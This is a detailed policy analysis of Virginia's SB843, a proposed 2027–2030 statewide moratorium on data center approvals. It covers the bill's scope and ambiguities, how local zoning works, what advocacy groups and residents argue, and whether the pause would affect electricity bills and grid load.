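# Responses to SB843, Virginia's Proposed Three-Year Data Center Moratorium

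## What SB843 would stop, and for how long

Senate Bill 843 (SB843) would halt approvals of new data centers across Virginia for three years, from July 1, 2027 to July 1, 2030. Data centers are large buildings full of computers that store and process data for online services, and they use a lot of electricity. Russet Perry, a Democratic state senator from Loudoun County, released the draft on October 13, 2026, according to Potomac Local News' *Perry proposes statewide data center moratorium bill* (2026). The General Assembly, Virginia's legislature, will consider it in the session that opens in January 2027.

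Perry filed the bill with Danica Roem, a Democratic senator from Prince William County, according to *Virginia lawmakers propose moratoriums on new data centers* (Williamsburg Yorktown Daily, 2026). Roem is a co-patron, Virginia's term for a co-sponsor. Prince William has data centers, and Perry represents the state's "data center alley," as Thompson (2026) called it in *State Senator Files Legislation for Three-Year Moratorium on New Data Centers*.

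Virginia has the largest concentration of data centers in the world, according to MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation. The news site Virginia Mercury reports more than 680, a figure that also appears in The Alexandria Brief's *Data center moratorium bills stack up ahead of Virginia legislative session* (2026). That count includes both operating and planned facilities, so it doesn't show how many projects SB843 would apply to.

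Tax policy partly explains the cluster. Since 2010 Virginia has waived sales tax on computer equipment and software for operators who invest and hire enough. *Virginia General Assembly proposes to eliminate sales and use tax exemption* (2026), from the law firm DLA Piper, credits the waiver with helping to attract the industry. But the waiver applies statewide, so it can't explain why so many of the buildings are in Loudoun County. Loudoun's lead goes back to the 1990s, when northern Virginia had one of the internet's first big exchange points and AOL moved its headquarters to Dulles, in Loudoun. Fiber-optic cable followed, and operators who want short, fast links to other networks have built near it ever since.

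### Who decides what gets built

Virginia follows the Dillon Rule, the doctrine that counties, cities and towns have only the powers the state grants them. Zoning is one of those powers, and the state attaches conditions to it. For example, before a locality decides on a rezoning for a new high energy use facility, a category that includes large data centers, the Code of Virginia requires it to have the electric utility describe the substations that would serve the site and the transmission voltage the site would need. The locality still decides whether to approve the rezoning.

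It is less clear whether a county may declare a pause itself. Stafford County's board holds that it "does not have the legal authority" for a moratorium on new applications, according to FOX 5 DC's *Loudoun County weighs data center pause as Spanberger opposes statewide ban*. It instead deferred the applications for one project, the Potomac Creek Campus, and asked its staff to look for a way to pause. Fluvanna County's board, however, passed a motion in September 2025 that stopped new data center applications until the end of January 2026, while staff rewrote the zoning rules. That pause is the only Virginia entry in *Virginia Moratoria* (2026), a catalog of infrastructure moratoriums that runs to April 2026.

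Maryland counties with home rule have broader authority than Virginia counties, and several have used it. Prince George's County, for example, adopted a two-year moratorium in July 2026, according to the law firm Venable's *Data Center Moratoria Spread Across the DMV* (2026). A Virginia county that wants a moratorium has to use a power the state has already granted or ask for a new one.

SB843 would impose the moratorium on every locality, whether or not its board wanted one. County boards that wanted to slow development would gain legal support they may now lack, while those that wanted a data center, perhaps for the tax revenue, would lose the power to approve one until July 2030. Both results follow from the Dillon Rule, since the state can withdraw powers it has granted to localities.

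### The approvals the bill would bar

SB843 would stop localities from granting rezonings, special exceptions and special use permits for data centers, and from approving their site plans, Potomac Local News reports. *State senator calls for data center moratorium in Virginia* (Scott, 2026) also lists the plan of development, which is what some localities call a document much like a site plan.

These approvals come at different stages. A rezoning changes the uses allowed on a piece of land, and elected officials vote on it. A special exception is case-by-case permission for a use that the zoning allows only with that permission. State law, as quoted in a bill on another subject (Virginia General Assembly, 2026), defines a special exception as a use that needs a special use permit, so the two terms mean nearly the same thing. Because SB843 names both, a county can't avoid the moratorium by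 using one term instead of the other. The site plan comes later and sets where the buildings go, how big they are, how much open space remains and what public facilities the project needs.

The state half of the bill is broader. According to Potomac Local News, no state body could issue a permit, license, certificate, registration or any other approval for developing or siting a data center. The ban would also cover interconnection to the grid, electric distribution service, on-site power generation, and "related services." The two most important agencies here are the State Corporation Commission (SCC), which regulates electric utilities and their large power lines, and the Department of Environmental Quality (DEQ), which issues air and water permits, including those for backup generators. Scott reports that the ban also applies to every other state agency, which could include even a permit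 for a driveway onto a state highway.

According to Williamsburg Yorktown Daily, the ban on distribution lines, on-site power and related projects applies only to those that "solely" serve data centers. A substation that feeds both a data center and the subdivision next to it would seem to be exempt. So would most big transmission lines, because a utility can nearly always argue that a high-voltage line supports the wider grid. If the word is interpreted this way, SB843 would restrict transmission lines less than its supporters may expect.

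Neither Potomac Local News nor Scott reports how SB843 defines a data center, but other Virginia bills suggest a likely definition. HB1515, a House moratorium bill from the 2026 session, takes its definition from the subdivision of the state tax code that sorts business equipment into classes for local taxation, according to the bill's text in the Virginia General Assembly's *Siting of data centers; temporary moratorium*. Roem's own 2026 bill on data center zoning, SB94, cites the same subdivision. The tax definition depends on whether a building's main business is storing and processing digital data, so it would exclude a hospital with a server room. If SB843 uses different wording, it could cover different buildings.

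The moratorium on approvals would begin on July 1, 2027, when most new Virginia laws take effect, and would expire on July 1, 2030 without a further vote. Construction could continue during the moratorium on projects that had all their approvals by June 30, 2027. A project first approved in the summer of 2030 might not open until years later.

### Three projects on July 1, 2027

SB843's effect is clearest where land would need rezoning for a data center. If a farm's owner wanted to sell such land to a data center developer, the county could not grant the rezoning, and the project would wait until July 2030. But the reported ban covers only approvals, so a county might still accept the application, commission traffic studies and hold hearings, which would let the board vote in the first week of July 2030. A developer might also request a rezoning that allows several uses, including data centers.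 Whether that counts as a data center application would depend on wording that the press accounts do not settle.

If the owner hurried, a county could rezone the farm in the eight and a half months between the draft's release and the start date. But the project would still need a site plan, which is also on the list.

SB843 would go furthest beyond an ordinary zoning dispute by stopping by-right projects, which the zoning already allows. Elected officials take no separate vote on these projects. County staff check the site plan against the rules and approve it if it complies. Fluvanna's industrial districts worked this way until its board set out to require special use permits, and Governor Abigail Spanberger's September 2026 plan would end automatic local approval for data centers above 25 megawatts (Krishnan, 2026, *Gov. Spanberger Moves to Rein In Virginia’s Data Center Boom*). SB843 would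 stop by-right projects because they still need site plans, whereas a moratorium on rezonings alone would not affect them.

SB843 could block site plans that are already under review. Suppose a developer files in March 2027 and the county is still reviewing the plan on July 1. Roem's SB94, as introduced, applied only to applications submitted on or after its start date, according to the Virginia General Assembly's *Siting of data centers; property zoned for industrial use*. A similar clause in SB843 would protect this developer, but neither Potomac Local News nor Scott mentions one. Without it, the moratorium would apply based on the date of approval, and filing in March would make no difference.

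Counties have had to draw the same line. Data Center Frontier's *Henrico County, Virginia Moves To Slow Data Center Growth* reports that Henrico, outside Richmond, applied its new data center rules to projects that had already been rezoned but had neither final site plan approval nor construction under way. SB843 can sensibly be read the same way, with an approved site plan protecting a project. But accounts of the bill differ on building permits, which come after site plan approval. Williamsburg Yorktown Daily describes a ban on "building permits," while Potomac Local News and Scott don't include them among the local approvals. The Daily's wording may just be loose, but if it is accurate, a developer with an approved site plan and no building permit could not build.

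The hardest case is a data center that has every local approval, and perhaps its walls and roof, but is still waiting for electricity or an air permit for its generators. Read literally, the state half of the bill applies to it, because interconnection, distribution service and on-site generation are all on the list, and DEQ could not issue the air permit. A company could therefore finish a data center and be unable to turn it on until 2030.

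There is some reason to doubt that Perry intends to stop half-built projects that already have county approval. Krishnan (2026), in *Virginia Democratic Senator Proposes Statewide 3-Year Data Center Moratorium*, describes the target as "new" data centers and their energy infrastructure, and a half-built project with its zoning in place is arguably not new. Perry's public statement likewise contrasts new data centers with those "already built," without mentioning half-built ones. But a project without a rezoning or a site plan can't be built anyway, so banning its interconnection adds little. The power provisions mainly affect projects that the county has already approved. Either the drafters wanted a redundant safeguard against unapproved projects, or they meant to reach approved ones, in which case developers would have strong reason to sue.

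The reported ban covers state approvals, but utilities connect buildings to power. The bill would block any connection that needs its own approval from the SCC. If a utility can connect a customer under terms the SCC approved long ago, the bill might not block the connection unless it also binds utilities directly. It is also unclear how the ban would affect data centers already in operation, whose owners replace generators, add halls and renew permits. Perry could resolve most of these questions by adding a sentence or two on pending and approved projects, which a committee would probably request.

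### Perry's reasons, and the missing plan

Perry argues that Virginia should not keep "rubber-stamping" new data centers when it cannot manage the ones it has. In a statement released with the draft and quoted by Potomac Local News, Perry said the industry had "grown unchecked and without guardrails for years" while families faced rising electric bills and huge transmission lines threatened homes, schools, churches and farms.

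Perry first sought to regulate data centers. In January 2025, a month after the legislature's research agency published a major study of data centers, Perry told reporters there were "no laws to reform" because the industry had "largely grown unchecked," according to Bisnow's *Virginia Lawmakers Launch Bipartisan Push To Stem Data Center Growth*. Perry sponsored a bill directing the SCC to investigate whether other customers were subsidizing data centers' energy costs, and warned that household bills could rise by as much as $37 a month by 2040, the Royal Examiner reported. Only four of about 20 data center bills survived that session, according to Cardinal News. After two years of asking for rules and getting few of them, Perry may have concluded that approvals have to stop first.

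Still, "without guardrails" was too strong by October 2026. Lawmakers considered 61 data center bills in the 2026 session and sent 15 to the governor, by MultiState's count. In June they passed a budget that added a new tax on data centers' electricity use but kept the sales tax exemption, according to Bloomberg Government's *Virginia Approves First-of-Its-Kind Energy Tax on Data Centers* (2026). Perry's point is stronger when applied to data centers' combined effects. A county board judges one site at a time, by its noise and effect on the neighbors, while the power lines and generating capacity it needs may be several counties away. The Virginia Conservation Network, an environmental group, made this complaint months before SB843. Its page *Bill of the Day*, last updated in May 2026, says that localities keep approving facilities without considering the cumulative impacts and that the state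 has no comprehensive oversight of its own.

A statewide plan would answer that complaint, and Potomac Local News describes the three years as time for Virginia to make one, covering the grid, transmission and the effect on ratepayers. But the provisions that it and Scott report are all prohibitions and dates. None requires an agency to write the plan, sets a deadline for it or funds the work, and the moratorium's end does not appear to depend on it. HB1515's pause, by contrast, would have ended once utilities had met every pending data center request for distribution service, or on July 1, 2028, if that came sooner. SB843, as reported, would end on a fixed date, and if Virginia had no plan by July 2030, localities would go back to approving data centers under whatever rules then existed.

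The state has one study under way. According to state senator Sturtevant (2026), the General Assembly directed its Joint Subcommittee on Tax Policy to examine data center incentives and impacts and to report by December 15, 2026. In August 2026, two months before SB843 appeared, Sturtevant argued that it was "backwards" to study a pause while projects kept advancing. But a report on incentives and impacts falls short of a plan for where the load should go and who should pay for the lines. If Perry wants the three years to produce that plan, the surest way would be to amend SB843 to name an agency to write it and set a due date well before July 2030.

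## Residents and environmental groups

Many of Virginia's environmental groups also want a statewide halt, but they want it to start immediately and last until the state adopts stronger protections, whereas SB843 has fixed dates.

### The October marches

On October 24, 2026, eleven days after Perry released the draft, people rallied at Capitol Square in Richmond for a data center moratorium. Nwoko (2026) reported in *Rally in Richmond to stop Virginia data centers* that "hundreds" attended and that attendees cited energy costs and the environment. The sponsors were CCAN Action Fund (the political arm of the Chesapeake Climate Action Network), the Sierra Club's Virginia chapter, the Virginia League of Conservation Voters, and Third Act Virginia, which organizes people over 60. On the event page, Action Network's *March for a Moratorium*, the sponsors said local speakers and elected leaders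 would take part. They demanded that Virginia work out how to protect communities "before approving any more data centers."

The rally was the last of eight marches in two weeks. Appalachian Voices, another environmental group, had published the full schedule in *March for a Moratorium* (2026) by October 9, four days before the draft came out. So the marches began as a call for a pause in general. It is unclear whether any speaker in Richmond endorsed SB843 by name, and the demand would fit several of the moratorium bills lawmakers have filed for 2027.

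More than 200 people marched in Roanoke on October 21, some of them concerned about two large sites Google was exploring in the region, according to WFIR's *Hundreds rally in Grandin Village demanding statewide data center moratorium* (2026).

Earlier events drew crowds of similar size. RVA Magazine's *I Went to the Data Center Town Hall at Studio Two Three* (2026) reports that close to 300 people attended an August town hall in Richmond. Henrico Citizen's *Henricoans among nearly 200 at Capitol Bell Tower rally* (2026) reports nearly 200 people at a July 11 rally at the Capitol, but WTVR (2026) reported "dozens," so small differences between these counts mean little. A turnout of a few hundred in a state of almost nine million people shows that the groups can organize, but not what most Virginians want.

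### From rules to a pause

At the start of 2026, the main campaign was for regulation. Some 200 people came to Richmond for the lobby day of the Virginia Data Center Reform Coalition, an alliance of more than 50 organizations that hoped the General Assembly would regulate data centers further, according to Cville Right Now's *Data center reformers converge on Richmond as Virginia awaits GA action*. The Virginia Conservation Network's bill list for that session had the same focus. The network supported 18 of the 19 bills listed, and only HB1515 proposed a pause. The others addressed issues such as backup generators, water reporting and the cost of power lines. Seven became law. The list predates SB843, so it doesn't show whether the network would support that bill's longer and broader halt.

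Seltzer reported in *Data center regulation was a hot topic in General Assembly* that some advocates already doubted the session's bills would do enough. In July, a League of Conservation Voters speaker said at the Capitol that lawmakers must "put an immediate pause on all state data center permitting" if they would not pass guardrails, WTVR reported. Three months later, the League was sponsoring marches for a pause regardless of whether lawmakers passed guardrails.

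The broadest call for a halt came on November 11, when more than a dozen organizations gathered in Hanover County, north of Richmond. They asked the state to stop all new permits and grid connections for data centers until it had stricter rules on water, energy infrastructure and siting (Heckt, 2026, *In Hanover County, environmental groups rally for statewide data center moratorium*). A few hundred feet away, workers were building a hyperscale data center, the very large kind that serves the biggest technology companies. The project was by-right, so it had not needed a public hearing.

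The Chesapeake Bay Foundation had changed its position on a moratorium. Jay Ford, its Virginia policy manager, said it had not supported one in the last session. The foundation works on water, and 2026 was a severe drought year. Nate Benforado of the Southern Environmental Law Center, a nonprofit law firm, saw urgency because the State Corporation Commission's reform of how utilities charge data centers was, he said, slow and incomplete. Some of the groups had stood beside Governor Spanberger at the launch of a regulatory plan in September, and several leading groups criticized the plan for not including a moratorium.

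These groups still want permanent rules. They disagree with the governor, and with their own earlier strategy, about whether counties and agencies should keep approving projects while lawmakers write those rules. The dispute is reasonable because a data center approved under weak rules may operate under them for decades.

But SB843 would only partly give these groups what they want. Its reported scope is close to the Hanover demand, since it covers both approvals and grid connections, but its start date of July 1, 2027 is not. "We don't have six months," said Elena Schlossberg of the Coalition to Protect Prince William County, and the start date was more than seven months away. The delay would give developers good reason to hurry, so the bill could cause a burst of approvals before it took effect. An earlier start would need a four-fifths vote in each chamber, which Virginia's constitution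 requires for emergency laws. Heckt describes Perry's bill but quotes no endorsement of it from any of these groups.

In *Help stop dirty data centers*, Chesapeake Climate Action Network petitions Congress for a nationwide moratorium on data center construction and upgrades until safeguards are in place. One of its conditions is that new data centers run entirely on clean energy. If data centers had to meet this condition with ordinary grid power, the halt could last well beyond SB843's three years, because Virginia's clean energy law gives Dominion Energy, the state's largest utility, until 2045 to stop selling power from fossil fuels.

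### The groups with narrower positions

The Piedmont Environmental Council, a land conservation group in northern and central Virginia, has made a more limited case for a pause. In early 2026, its representative Julie Bolthouse supported HB1515 as a "pro-orderly development bill" in the Virginia House of Delegates' *Public Comments for* HB1515. Bolthouse wrote that data centers with a combined load of 47 gigawatts were waiting for power from Dominion, that some customers in northern Virginia faced a seven-year wait, and that finished buildings stood without electricity while new developers looked for sites along proposed transmission lines. A pause on local approvals would let the utility serve the projects already in line before counties approved more.

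Art Howe made nearly the same argument for SaveOrangeCountyVA, a residents' group in Orange County. Howe stressed that HB1515 would let projects with approved site plans go ahead, including about 10 gigawatts' worth in the final stages of contracting with Dominion.

This argument works less well for SB843. HB1515 would have paused only local approvals, while utilities kept connecting customers. SB843's reported ban on interconnection could delay the projects Bolthouse and Howe wanted served first. A group could support HB1515 and, without contradicting itself, ask Perry to remove the interconnection ban from SB843. Krishnan's October report on SB843 lists Bolthouse among its subjects, which suggests that the council has commented on the bill, but the council's support for HB1515 doesn't establish its position on SB843.

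The Sierra Club's Virginia chapter backs a statewide pause and sponsored the October 24 rally. Heckt counts the Sierra Club among the groups that have tried for years to slow the industry.

Clean Virginia, which the millionaire Michael Bills started to counter Dominion's influence, has no known position on SB843 or on a moratorium. In January 2024, Dan Holmes, then its legislative director, described a proposal on data centers' transmission costs as a way to start a conversation about who should pay for grid upgrades, the Royal Examiner reported. That puts Clean Virginia closer to the groups that want permanent rules, but the statement is almost three years old and is weak evidence of the organization's current position.

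### What people near proposed sites object to

Residents explained their objections in detail in comments to the Virginia House of Delegates on HB1515. Of about 60 comments, all but two, which were on unrelated subjects, favored a pause or opposed data centers. About a third came from Goochland, a largely rural county west of Richmond where the board had recently acted to accommodate the industry.

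These commenters selected themselves. People who feel threatened by a nearby project have more reason to write than people who don't mind it, and campaigns encourage their supporters to comment. Two of the Goochland comments share most of their wording. So the near-unanimity is not a measure of opinion across Virginia, or even Goochland. The comments are much better evidence of what worries people near proposed sites, and which of those worries SB843 could address.

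**Home values** came up often in Goochland. In July 2025 the county announced a Technology Overlay District, a zoning layer meant to attract data centers, on land around several subdivisions. One resident, who had bought a new house there four months earlier, wrote that a developer now wanted to add 900 acres to the district for an eight-building campus next door. Another resident in the same over-55 community wrote that knowing about the plans would have influenced the decision to buy.

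Neither comment included sales figures, so they are stronger evidence of fear about home values than of an actual loss. The fear is understandable, especially for retired people who may have put most of their savings into a house. But SB843 wouldn't remove the overlay district, so anyone buying next to it in 2028 would still know that the county might approve a data center there after July 2030, and might offer less as a result.

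Residents also worried about noise and fumes from the diesel generators that data centers keep for power failures. A Stafford resident argued that these could run for long periods during a grid emergency, when families were already coping with extreme heat or cold. This concern is plausible, and more serious where many data centers are close together. Some of the health claims are weaker. A Goochland commenter said their son had never had bronchitis until moving to South Riding, in Loudoun County, but a single case can't show that data centers caused it.

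SB843 would help people near sites that have no approval yet, but it would not affect data centers that are already running. According to Heckt, more than 400 of the roughly 680 operating and planned data centers are in operation. People who live near those would gain more from the noise rules that DEQ is developing.

Water was the main complaint around Roanoke. One commenter's ten-year-old daughter had spoken publicly against a Google data center in Botetourt County that would draw on Carvins Cove, a source of the region's drinking water. People also urged Henrico's leaders, "Don't give water to data centers," according to the headline of Henrico Citizen's *Central Virginians urge Henrico leaders*.

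A data center's water use depends heavily on how it cools its computers. Heckt reported that evaporative systems can use hundreds of millions of gallons a year. DEQ is studying "water scarcity areas" where the state would limit data centers that use such systems, but only east of Interstate 95, and Botetourt lies far to the west. The limits therefore wouldn't help opponents of the Google project there, but a statewide moratorium could if Google still needed an approval when the moratorium began.

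**Land** is harder to protect with a moratorium because much of the damage residents fear comes from power lines. States Newsroom's *In Richmond, Virginians rally against data centers and more state headlines* (2026) included a July headline about a northern Virginia homeowner who might lose a third of a property to a high-voltage line for a data center. SB843 would help that homeowner only if the line served data centers alone. Seltzer quotes a claim that energy and water infrastructure will affect 100 times more land than the data centers themselves. The quotation includes no calculation, so the number deserves little weight, though power lines and reservoirs clearly do extend far beyond the data center sites.

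Many commenters also blamed data centers for higher electric bills, but distrust of county boards best explains their support for state action. A Goochland couple wrote that their five supervisors had ignored emails, phone calls and "hundreds of presentations" at hearings before voting for the overlay district in November 2025. A member of the Southwestern Virginia Data Center Transparency Alliance, a Roanoke-area group, accused Botetourt's board of spending a year and a half on a deal with Google without public input. Another Goochland resident claimed that local government had broken state law to change its land use rules quickly, but did not say which law.

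These accounts come from one side. SB843 addresses residents' distrust of their county boards more directly than their other complaints, because it would bar boards from approving data centers for three years. A rule on noise or water would leave the current supervisors able to approve more. Most Virginia counties will elect supervisors in November 2027, so residents could replace a board they distrust before the moratorium ended.

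The movement's demands can conflict. The Chesapeake Climate Action Network says in its petition that communities should "get the final say" on data centers, while many of the HB1515 commenters wanted the state to overrule their elected boards, which they felt no longer represented the community. The two demands are compatible where residents oppose data centers, but if residents of a county wanted one, SB843 would take away their say until 2030.

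### Opponents of a halt, and the polls

Residents who would welcome a data center are much less visible. None commented on HB1515, perhaps because people rarely organize for a benefit they might receive later.

Landowners have the clearest reason to object. The owners of the 900 acres in Goochland, for example, could lose their buyer during a three-year wait. One commenter who supported HB1515 argued that counties give landowners false hope by inviting data centers where there is no electricity for them. That is a fair point where the wait for power is long, but an owner with a willing buyer may still prefer to try for a sale.

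Workers' views have come mostly secondhand. Nicole Riley of the Data Center Coalition, an industry group, said that labor unions were among those who consider a statewide moratorium "the wrong approach," Heckt reported. Riley did not name any unions in her statement. Construction workers have an interest in steady approvals because a three-year gap would leave them with less to build once current projects were finished. They might feel the effect most around 2029 or 2030.

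In February, Cardinal News (2026) cited a Christopher Newport University poll in which 63% of Virginians wanted laws requiring new data centers to get their energy from renewable or nuclear sources. Opponents of all data centers could support that permanent rule, and so could people who would welcome a data center next to a nuclear plant. The poll therefore doesn't show how common each view is or how many Virginians support a statewide pause.

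## Whether a pause would lower electricity bills or relieve the grid

SB843 would probably not lower anyone's electricity bill, but it might make bills rise more slowly. That effect would come mostly after 2030, because much of the growth in electricity demand before then will come from data centers that already have contracts with Dominion. The effect would be larger and come sooner if SB843 also kept approved data centers from connecting to the grid, which its reported wording seems to do.

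There is good evidence that data centers raise household bills, but much less that three years without approvals would hold them down.

### From a data center to a household bill

Part of every electric bill pays power plants to be available on the hottest and coldest days. PJM, which operates the regional grid and wholesale power market, buys this availability, called capacity, in advance auctions. Utilities pay for capacity according to how much power their customers draw when demand on the grid peaks. Data centers run around the clock, so nearly all of their load counts toward that peak. If load grows faster than companies build power plants, the price of capacity rises for the whole region, including in places with no data centers.

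Capacity cost $28.92 per megawatt per day across most of PJM in the year that began in June 2024. The next year it cost $269.92 in most of PJM but $444.26 in the zone that includes Dominion. PJM's independent market monitor attributed about $9.3 billion of that year's total capacity cost to data centers. In the December 2025 auction, for 2027–28, the price hit a cap of $333.44.

A household that draws 3 kilowatts at the peak accounts for about $32 a year of capacity at the 2024 price and about $365 at the cap. Its bill would rise by less than the difference, because Dominion's own power plants earn the same price, which offsets much of the cost. But customers could soon feel price changes faster. In the rate case that the Virginia State Corporation Commission (2025) decided that November, Dominion proposed moving capacity costs from its base rates to its fuel charge, which it adjusts more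 often.

New power plants affect bills more slowly and for longer, because Dominion recovers what it spends on them, plus a profit, over decades. The long-term plan it filed on October 15, 2026 calls for nearly 9 gigawatts of new gas plants, more than its existing gas fleet in Virginia, according to Marcellus Drilling News' *Dominion Talks Batteries, Plans 9 GW of Gas; Merger Nears Showdown* (2026). Dominion plans for the load of its whole system, according to its *SCC Directed 2024 IRP Supplement*, so no one can say that one of these plants is for data centers and another for houses.

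Transmission is easier to trace to data centers. In 2024 the SCC made Dominion identify which of its roughly 200 planned transmission projects were needed only because of data centers. About half were, and two or three dozen more would serve data centers along with other customers, according to Route Fifty's *Dominion reveals the true cost of data centers* (2024). The biggest lines are harder to attribute to data centers alone. Valley Link, for example, would run 115 miles from Lynchburg to Culpeper to bring more power to northern Virginia's data centers, but it would also be part of a grid that everyone uses.

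The SCC then divides these costs among customer classes, largely by how much electricity each class uses at peak times. A class that grows quickly takes on a bigger share, so some of the cost of data center growth falls on data centers automatically. Households can still pay more even as their share falls. If residential customers paid 40% of a $1 billion cost one year and 35% of a $1.5 billion cost a few years later, their payments would rise from $400 million to $525 million.

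Dominion's newest rate class, GS-5, addresses a different risk, that a data center will request a lot of power and then not use it. The SCC created GS-5 in November 2025 for customers that need 25 megawatts or more. Starting in January 2027, these customers must pay for at least 85% of their contracted transmission and distribution capacity and 60% of their contracted generation capacity, even if they use less.

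### What has changed since JLARC's study

The Joint Legislative Audit and Review Commission (JLARC), the General Assembly's research agency, found in December 2024 that data centers were paying their fair share under the rates at the time. It also warned that those rates might not protect other customers for long, because serving the expected growth would raise costs for everyone. JLARC estimated that a typical Dominion household could pay $14 to $37 more a month by 2040, not counting inflation. The $37 that Perry cited in 2025 is the top of that range.

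The industry's supporters can accurately cite JLARC's finding about current rates, and its critics can accurately cite JLARC's projection. Clean Virginia's *Dominions 2025 Rate Case Issue Alert* (2025) used JLARC's warning to argue that a new customer class wouldn't protect households unless the SCC also changed how it divided costs between classes.

By the summer of 2026, some SCC staff thought data centers were no longer covering their costs. Andrew Major, an SCC attorney, said "there remains a glaring cross-class subsidization" that benefits new large customers (DiGangi, 2026, *Virginia SCC weighs Dominion data center transmission cost allocation*). JLARC could still have been right in 2024, because it was judging the rates that existing data centers paid, while Major was describing the cost of connecting new ones, which Dominion was spreading across all its customers.

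On July 31, 2026, the SCC ordered Dominion to stop spreading some transmission costs across its customers. Large new customers will have to pay up front toward the substations and lines that connect them to the main grid, according to Utility Dive's *Dominion ordered to directly assign some transmission costs to data centers* (2026). Google and Amazon had asked for voluntary payments, but the SCC made them mandatory. It also approved a formula that divides transmission costs among customer classes based on their load at 12 peaks, with an adjustment that moved costs toward the largest users. Dominion was seeking about $1.5 billion for transmission, and the new formula cut the resulting increase for a typical household from $2.90 a month to $0.94.

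The Virginia State Corporation Commission's *Response to Senator Lucas Letter* (2026) had already estimated in February that a broader proposal to reallocate costs would cut the typical residential bill by about $5.52 a month in 2027. The estimate is for a household using 1,000 kilowatt-hours a month and assumes that the commission approves the proposal. The saving would come from changing who pays, without stopping any data centers.

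Under Dominion's October 2026 plan, bills could rise by more than $100 over 20 years as data center demand grows, according to Locke (2026) in *Data center demand surges*. Data centers would not be responsible for all of that increase. In *Direct Testimony of Devi Glick* (2025), Glick named data center growth and the state's clean energy law as the two main drivers of Dominion's previous plan. Glick was testifying for the Sierra Club and the Natural Resources Defense Council, which had no reason to exaggerate the cost of clean energy. Twenty-year projections also depend on guesses about prices. The Virginia State Corporation Commission wrote in its *Final Order* (2025) on the previous plan that it was concerned about the accuracy of Dominion's "ever-increasing capacity price forecast."

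### The load already under contract

On October 30, 2026, Dominion's chief financial officer, Steven Ridge, said the company had 54.9 gigawatts of data center capacity "in various stages of contracting" (DiGangi, 2026, *Dominion sees $137M net income boost from rate increase*). Dominion's record peak demand, across all its customers, is 24.7 gigawatts. *Dominion prepares for 70,000 MW in data center demand* (JoJack, 2026) reports data center requests of about 70 gigawatts.

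These totals are a poor guide to how much power data centers will use. In a January 2026 letter to PJM, Dominion's data center director describes what each contract requires (Blackwell 2026). A developer that controls a site and has submitted an engineered site plan can sign an engineering letter and put down $250,000 for an engineering study, with no obligation to build. To go ahead, it must sign a construction letter, which reserves capacity and requires it to repay Dominion's spending if the project falls through. Before the power comes on, it must also sign an electric service agreement, which sets the final capacity and the rate.

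In July 2025 Dominion had 47 gigawatts under contract, of which 30.1 were only at the engineering stage, 7.1 had construction letters, and 9.8 had service agreements. By October 2026 the capacity under service agreements had passed 12 gigawatts.

Even a data center with a service agreement may use much less power than it has reserved. Dominion's data centers drew 4 gigawatts at the system's peak in 2025, about 40% of the capacity in their service agreements. Some were still installing computers. *Data Center Forecasting*, a presentation that appears to use Dominion's records, notes that companies that rent out data center space compete for the same tenants, so several may reserve power for business that only one will win. The presentation shows data center demand growing quickly, from 0.46 gigawatts in 2013 to 3.5 in 2024, but that is still far below 55 gigawatts.

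Dominion forecasts 16.6 gigawatts of data center demand by 2046. Blackwell wrote that 16.9 gigawatts of construction letters and service agreements support that forecast through 2045. But this compares contracted capacity with actual demand, and Blackwell warned in the same letter that the two differ. If customers keep using 40% of what they reserve, those contracts would produce less than 7 gigawatts of demand, and Dominion would need many of the projects now at the engineering stage to reach its forecast.

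The statewide commitment is larger than Dominion's numbers show, because they also leave out data centers that buy power from electric cooperatives, the member-owned utilities that serve parts of northern Virginia and much of the countryside.

PJM uses forecasts from utilities like Dominion to build its own. In January 2026 it projected that the region's summer peak demand would grow from about 156 gigawatts to about 222 in ten years, largely because of data centers. Virginia lawmakers have had doubts about the utilities' forecasts. The Virginia General Assembly's *An Act to amend and reenact § 56-598* (2026) requires the SCC to investigate electric load forecasts.

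### How much of it SB843 would stop

The table applies two readings of SB843 to Dominion's contracts as of July 2025, the date of Blackwell's breakdown. It estimates peak load at 40% of capacity, roughly the 2025 rate, and at 70%, an assumed rate for buildings that have had time to fill up.

| Contract | Capacity | Peak load at 40% | Peak load at 70% | If SB843 reaches only new sites | If it also blocks connections |
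|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Service agreement | 9.8 GW | 3.9 GW | 6.9 GW | Continues | Continues |
| Construction letter | 7.1 GW | 2.8 GW | 5.0 GW | Continues | Waits until July 2030 |
| Engineering letter | 30.1 GW | 12.0 GW | 21.1 GW | Waits if it lacks local approval | Waits until July 2030 |

If SB843 applies only to new sites, projects with construction letters and service agreements would go ahead, and their combined peak would be between 6.8 and 11.8 gigawatts. Data centers drew 4 gigawatts in 2025, so their load could grow by about 3 to 8 gigawatts without new approvals.

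Dominion's forecast implies average growth of about 0.6 gigawatts a year. At that pace, existing contracts could supply all the growth until about 2030 on the low estimate and until 2038 on the high one. The halt would surely stop some projects, but total load might barely change while it lasted. Three years of average growth, or 1.8 gigawatts, is a reasonable guess at the most load this version of SB843 would delay.

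The effects of a pause would also take years to appear. According to Blackwell, an engineering study takes 9 to 12 months, the developer then has up to six months to sign a construction letter, and power typically arrives three years after that. A project that started this process in July 2027 would get electricity in 2031 or 2032, and might need several more years to reach its full load. The effect would be even smaller if developers rushed to win approvals before the deadline.

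Under the other reading, SB843 would block connections, so projects with construction letters would have to wait too. Dominion would have expected most of these to start drawing power within about three years. If Dominion has about as many such projects in July 2027 as it had in July 2025, the halt would hold back another 2.8 to 5 gigawatts, or 11% to 20% of its record peak. That would give the grid real relief before 2030, but developers would also be most likely to challenge this version in court.

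The reported ban on approving on-site generation would reduce that relief, because a data center that runs on its own gas turbines or batteries draws less power from the grid.

Either version of the moratorium might have little effect on the capacity prices that feed into electricity bills. In the December 2025 auction, PJM fell about 6.6 gigawatts short of the capacity it wanted, and the price would have stayed at the cap even with 5 gigawatts less demand. If companies build enough power plants to end the shortage, cutting demand by a few gigawatts could lower the price for everyone in PJM. Until then, it would mostly shrink the shortage, which would help reliability but not lower bills.

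Customers would save the most on power plants that Dominion never had to build. But a three-year halt would only postpone demand, unless developers gave up on Virginia altogether. If the SCC let Dominion delay a gas plant from 2033 to 2036, customers would save three years of payments on it and then start paying. The SCC earlier made Dominion model a future with no further data center growth, which Dominion called unrealistic, as WHRO (2024) reported. That objection is reasonable, and the model can't settle the argument over SB843, because a temporary halt would remove far less growth than the model did.

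### If the data centers go elsewhere

PJM covers all or part of 13 states and the District of Columbia. A developer that can't build in Loudoun might build in Ohio or Pennsylvania, where its data center would need capacity from the same auction. Virginians would then pay the higher capacity price without getting the tax revenue. This is a strong objection, as far as capacity costs are concerned, to a halt by any single state.

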